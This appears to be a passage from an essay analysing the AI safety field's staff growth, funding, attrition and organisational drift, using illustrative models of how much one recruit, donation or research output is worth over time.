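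AI safety organisations may really be that durable, but McAleese's search method probably explains part of the record. He searched for organisations in 2025 with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers. A four-person group that closed in 2022 and let its website lapse would be hard to find this way. The directory described in *Map of AI Safety v2* would be a better place to look for closures because it has a "graveyard" for discontinued projects. Each closure missing from McAleese's list makes the earlier field look smaller than it was, and so makes growth look faster.

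Readers also corrected individual entries. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 technical staff rather than the 10 listed, and that the list left out many Chinese groups. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of its 25 people did relevant work. Errors like these affect the total more than the growth rate, unless they have become more or less common over time.

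Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. In March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) said that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. But Olson looked mainly at the AI companies, and most of the people on McAleese's lists work elsewhere.

### Money has grown faster than staff

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, whose giving adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. The list counts some money twice when one funder passes it to another, and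 it has no 2025 figure for two funders, but funding has clearly grown much faster than any estimate of staff numbers.

Coefficient Giving is spending more because it thinks transformative AI may come soon, and because it expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. The increase is therefore not compounding in the sense of early donations earning a return. Earlier investment in people did help, since people have to decide where the money goes. The post credits three colleagues who had worked on these problems for many years before most people took an interest, and says that staff time is still the main limit on what the funder can do.

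### Counting departures twice

These staff growth rates are all net, so they already account for departures. Suppose the field has 1,100 people and grows by 20% in a year. If 110 people leave, 330 must have joined, a gross inflow of 30%. Subtracting 10% from the growth rate for attrition would count those 110 departures twice. Over fifteen years, that mistake lowers the forecast from about 16,900 people to 4,600.

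Total funding has more than tripled, which also obscures the loss of some funders. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Manifund also reports that the AI companies' joint safety fund appears to be winding down, and that another foundation seems never to have provided the $20 million a year it once announced.

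Forecasters can therefore project the field's size without a separate attrition rate, as long as people keep joining and leaving much as before. But a donor deciding whether to train ten more people needs that rate, because those ten may leave and people who would have joined anyway don't make up for the loss.

The donor also needs to know how many of the 330 newcomers joined because of existing members. If half did, the average member recruits 0.15 people a year. Since each member also has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the return on a recruit is about 5% a year, while the field grows by 20%. If existing members brought in only 110 newcomers, recruits only replace themselves and the return is zero. If they brought in all 330, the return equals the field's growth rate.

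Nobody has measured how much of the growth these losses remove, but a lack of interested people no longer seems to be holding the field back. According to Kidd, applications to MATS are growing by 80% a year from prospective fellows and 120% from prospective mentors, while the number of working researchers is growing by 25%. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, he adds that MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Research fellowships may together produce 2,000 or more people in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025.

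When more than twenty people apply for each place, persuading one more to apply mostly changes who gets in. The field gains only to the extent that the new applicant is better than the person she displaces, and that gain may be small. Kidd concludes that the field needs more founders to create places. One reader replied that companies like Anthropic can already absorb a great many people, so anyone who only wanted a bigger field could send people there. That is true, but the option is useful only to those who think such jobs make AI safer.

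### What one recruit becomes

The calculations below use the middle case above, in which members recruit at 15% a year. This rate is an illustrative assumption that no survey supports. The table shows how many active members one recruit has become after 5, 15 and 30 years.

| Yearly loss | 5 years | 15 years | 30 years | Share removed by year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 9.5 | 90 | 0% |
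| 2% | 1.9 | 7.0 | 49 | 26% |
| 5% | 1.6 | 4.5 | 20 | 53% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 78% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 95% |
| High at first, then falling | 1.2 | 2.7 | 9.6 | 71% |

If the loss rate is constant, the share of the potential total (the total without departures) that is lost depends only on that rate and the time elapsed, because recruitment at rate r multiplies the total by e^(rt) and departures at rate δ multiply it by e^(−δt). At a loss rate of 10% a year, departures remove 39% of the potential total after five years, 78% after fifteen and 95% after thirty.

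Whether the growth left after losses is still a good return depends on the recruitment rate. With a 10% annual loss, one recruit becomes 0.5 members after fifteen years if members recruit at 5% a year, 1.0 if they recruit at 10%, and 9.5 if they recruit at 25%. So a movement can lose most of its potential growth and still produce a large return on the investment.

The last row uses the earlier mixed group of committed and casual recruits. After five years, this group has kept about as many of its original members as a group with a constant 10% loss, but it has grown slightly less because people who leave early recruit nobody afterwards. By year thirty, it is more than twice as large as the constant-loss group. This assumes that casual members recruit as well as committed ones while they stay, and that each new generation contains the same mix.

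People who expect AI to arrive late have the most reason to find out what the loss rate is. After five years, a recruit with a 2% annual loss rate is worth 1.5 times as much as one with a 10% rate. After fifteen years the ratio is 3.3, and after thirty it is 11. Longer timelines make recruitment look better, but the estimate also depends more on the loss rate, which nobody has measured for AI safety.

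The loss rates in the table come from the effective altruism movement. Losses of 2–5% a year match those among its staff and other well-connected members, 10% is a fair guess for its wider membership, and the pledge records give about 20% for everyone who signed, including those who never recorded a gift. A trainee who finds a good job and friends in AI safety probably belongs near the top of the table, while one who finishes a course and returns to an unrelated job may belong near the bottom.

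These rates may be too optimistic for recent recruits. In the discussion of Kidd's post, one critic of MATS claimed that half of the fellows finish unable to explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd answered that fellows' technical ability had risen steadily. Someone who had attended two cohorts thought the criticism "somewhat true", but found that a significant minority of fellows had ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book before it came out. The critic and Kidd may both be right, because a growing programme will run out of applicants who have cared about the problem for years, and their replacements may be better engineers with less reason to stay.

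The 30-year column is not very reliable. A field of 1,100 people that grew 90-fold would have about 99,000, and recruitment would probably slow long before then. The recruitment rate could also change with public opinion, which could shift in either direction as AI improves.

### A shock to the whole field

The figures so far are for losses that arrive evenly. With a 10% yearly loss, a single event that also removed 53% of members at any time in the fifteen years would cancel the whole gain, leaving one member for each original recruit. The event would have to remove 78% at a 5% yearly loss and 86% at 2%. FTX's collapse removed a far smaller share of effective altruism's existing members.

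But new pledges fell by 62% in the year after the collapse, and a slump in recruitment reduces the final total even if nobody leaves. Suppose a scandal cuts recruitment by members by the same 62%, from 15% to 5.7% a year, for three years. One recruit then becomes 1.6 members by year fifteen instead of 2.1, which has the same effect on the final total as losing 24% of the membership at once. Recruitment would have to stay that low for about eight years to cancel the gain completely.

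Fewer people might also join unprompted. An accident with AI could instead bring more people in. The incidents of 2026 may already have done so, but no existing count could show it.

On Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving's share of total funding falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, because other funders are growing too. If it suddenly stopped giving, the remaining funders would still have about $850 million a year, 50% more than all thirteen funders gave in 2025. That could in principle sustain the field at roughly its recent size, but organisations that had just tripled their staff would have to dismiss people within months, and many of those people would find jobs outside AI safety.

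Part of the remaining money is also exposed to a crash in AI shares, because Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to be the second-largest funder in 2026.

### When an organisation turns harmful

Suppose a donor helps to found an organisation that grows by 15% a year and has a 5% chance each year of drifting. This drift rate is pessimistic, since the rough list of twenty safety organisations gave between 1.3% and 3.3%. If the organisation drifts, it keeps growing and does k units of harm for every unit of good it would otherwise have done.

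| Harm after drifting (k) | Expected contribution in year 15 (year 0 = 1) | Yearly contribution turns negative | Running total reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 | after 32 years | after 40 years |
| 1 | −0.5 | after 14 years | after 20 years |
| 3 | −10.5 | after 6 years | after 10 years |

In the middle row, the organisation has a 47% chance of still being on mission after fifteen years, so good and harm almost balance. But by then it is 9.5 times its original size, so the slight net harm each year is half as large as the good the founding team used to do in a year. If the organisation had stayed the same size, harm would have taken 32 years to cancel all the earlier good, instead of 20.

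The outlook is better at the measured rates of drift. With k = 1, the yearly contribution turns negative after 21 years at a drift rate of 3.3% and after 53 years at 1.3%. A donor who expects transformative AI within fifteen years could reasonably accept that risk for an ordinary safety organisation. If the organisation builds frontier models, k might be well above 1, and the chance of drift is probably above average too.

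Individuals can also do harm after they leave. At 15% annual recruitment and 10% annual loss, one recruit leads to about 4.4 people having joined by year fifteen, including the recruit. Of these, 2.1 are still active and 2.2 have left. If a quarter of the leavers go into capabilities work and stay there, which is roughly what Clay's estimate for fellowship alumni would allow, and each cancels the work of one safety researcher, the net total falls from 2.1 to about 1.6. If each cancels the work of two, it falls to about one, the equivalent of the original recruit.

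Recruitment for AI safety can lead people into capabilities work. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, someone who had helped MIRI with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled the participant whose plans had changed most obviously. This person arrived with little interest in AI safety, left intending to work on it, and a few months later took a capabilities job at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. One memorable case can't show how often this happens. To find out, a programme would have to count these outcomes as well as its successes.

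### People, money and research

A donor who doesn't want to rely on recruits can save the money or fund research instead. The table compares what remains of each investment, using the 7% return and the drift rates discussed earlier. The research figures are based on a guess that findings lose half their relevance every five years.

| Investment | 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruit, with 15% recruitment and 10% loss | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
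| Money earning 7%, with 2% drift | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Money earning 7%, with 10% drift | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Published research | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The first two rows are nearly the same only because of the rates chosen. They also leave out the work done and the salaries paid while the donor waits. By year fifteen, the recruit and those who followed have worked about 22 years in total, and some of that work may have been valuable. At $150,000 a year, their salaries would come to about $3.3 million, while money in a fund has only small administrative costs.

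Money and people are also worth more together, since funders need people who can judge applications and trained researchers need to be paid. In 2026 money seems less scarce than people. If staff numbers grow by 25% while funding more than triples, there will be about 2.6 times as much money per worker as a year earlier. A dollar saved from 2025 would then achieve less than if it had been spent that year, and the 7% return wouldn't make up the difference.

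Coefficient Giving also favours spending early because organisations need time to hire people and make plans. It thinks money they receive now is worth more than money that arrives in two years. This favours compounding through organisations over compounding through the stock market. The argument is weaker for someone who thinks AI is twenty years away, since organisations would then have plenty of time to grow later.

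The table's row for published research, which looks like the worst investment, measures obsolescence rather than departures. When the technology changes, much of a field's research may lose value at the same time. A mathematical result about agents in general could stay useful for decades, while a method for testing one company's 2026 model might last a year.

The quantity of research has grown too. A paper cited in a comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* found fewer than 20 new preprints and posts on AI alignment in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022, growth of over 80% a year. Most of the increase came from forum posts, so this rate probably overstates the growth in serious research. Still, a good paper from 2017 could attract attention that a better one might not get today. If people also joined the field because of it, some of its value belongs in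 the first row of the table, where it can grow.

### Keeping people or finding more

In the simple model, lowering the yearly loss rate by one percentage point has the same effect as raising the recruitment rate by one point. Cutting losses from 10% to 9%, or raising recruitment from 15% to 16%, means 11 more people a year in a field of 1,100, and makes the total 16% larger after fifteen years than it would otherwise have been.

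The benefit of reducing losses depends on how high they already are. If the loss is only 2% a year, preventing every departure would raise the fifteen-year total by 35%, while raising recruitment from 15% to 20% would more than double it. If the loss is 20%, halving it would make the total about 4.5 times as large. Without that reduction, most of any additional recruits would also leave.

Someone who has stayed for several years is also worth more than a newcomer. In the mixed group, a member who has stayed five years is probably one of the committed ones, and in the long run will account for about 1.3 times as many future members as a new recruit. This figure doesn't include the value of what the person has learned. In a field short of experienced people, a researcher who can supervise others would be worth several beginners.

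The field's loss also depends on how easily the person who leaves can be replaced, which headcounts don't measure. If a recent graduate leaves a junior post that a hundred others applied for, the employer can probably replace her within weeks, and the field loses little besides her training. A senior researcher may have no replacement, and the junior people she supervised may leave after her.

A recruitment programme spends money on people who might join, but a pay rise or better benefits go to all staff, including the majority who would have stayed anyway. Suppose an organisation with 100 staff loses ten a year, and spending an extra £2,000 on each of the 100 halves the losses. It spends £200,000 to keep five people, or £40,000 per person. BlueDot spent about £7,500 for each extra person it brought into the field, so recruitment looks much cheaper.

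That comparison is fair for junior staff. But BlueDot's figure covers only its own course, and the people it brought in were at most two years into a new career. If replacing a senior researcher takes a year of searching and another year of training, £40,000 to keep her is cheap. The organisation could get more from the money by spending it only on people who are hard to replace, although its other staff might resent that and some might leave.
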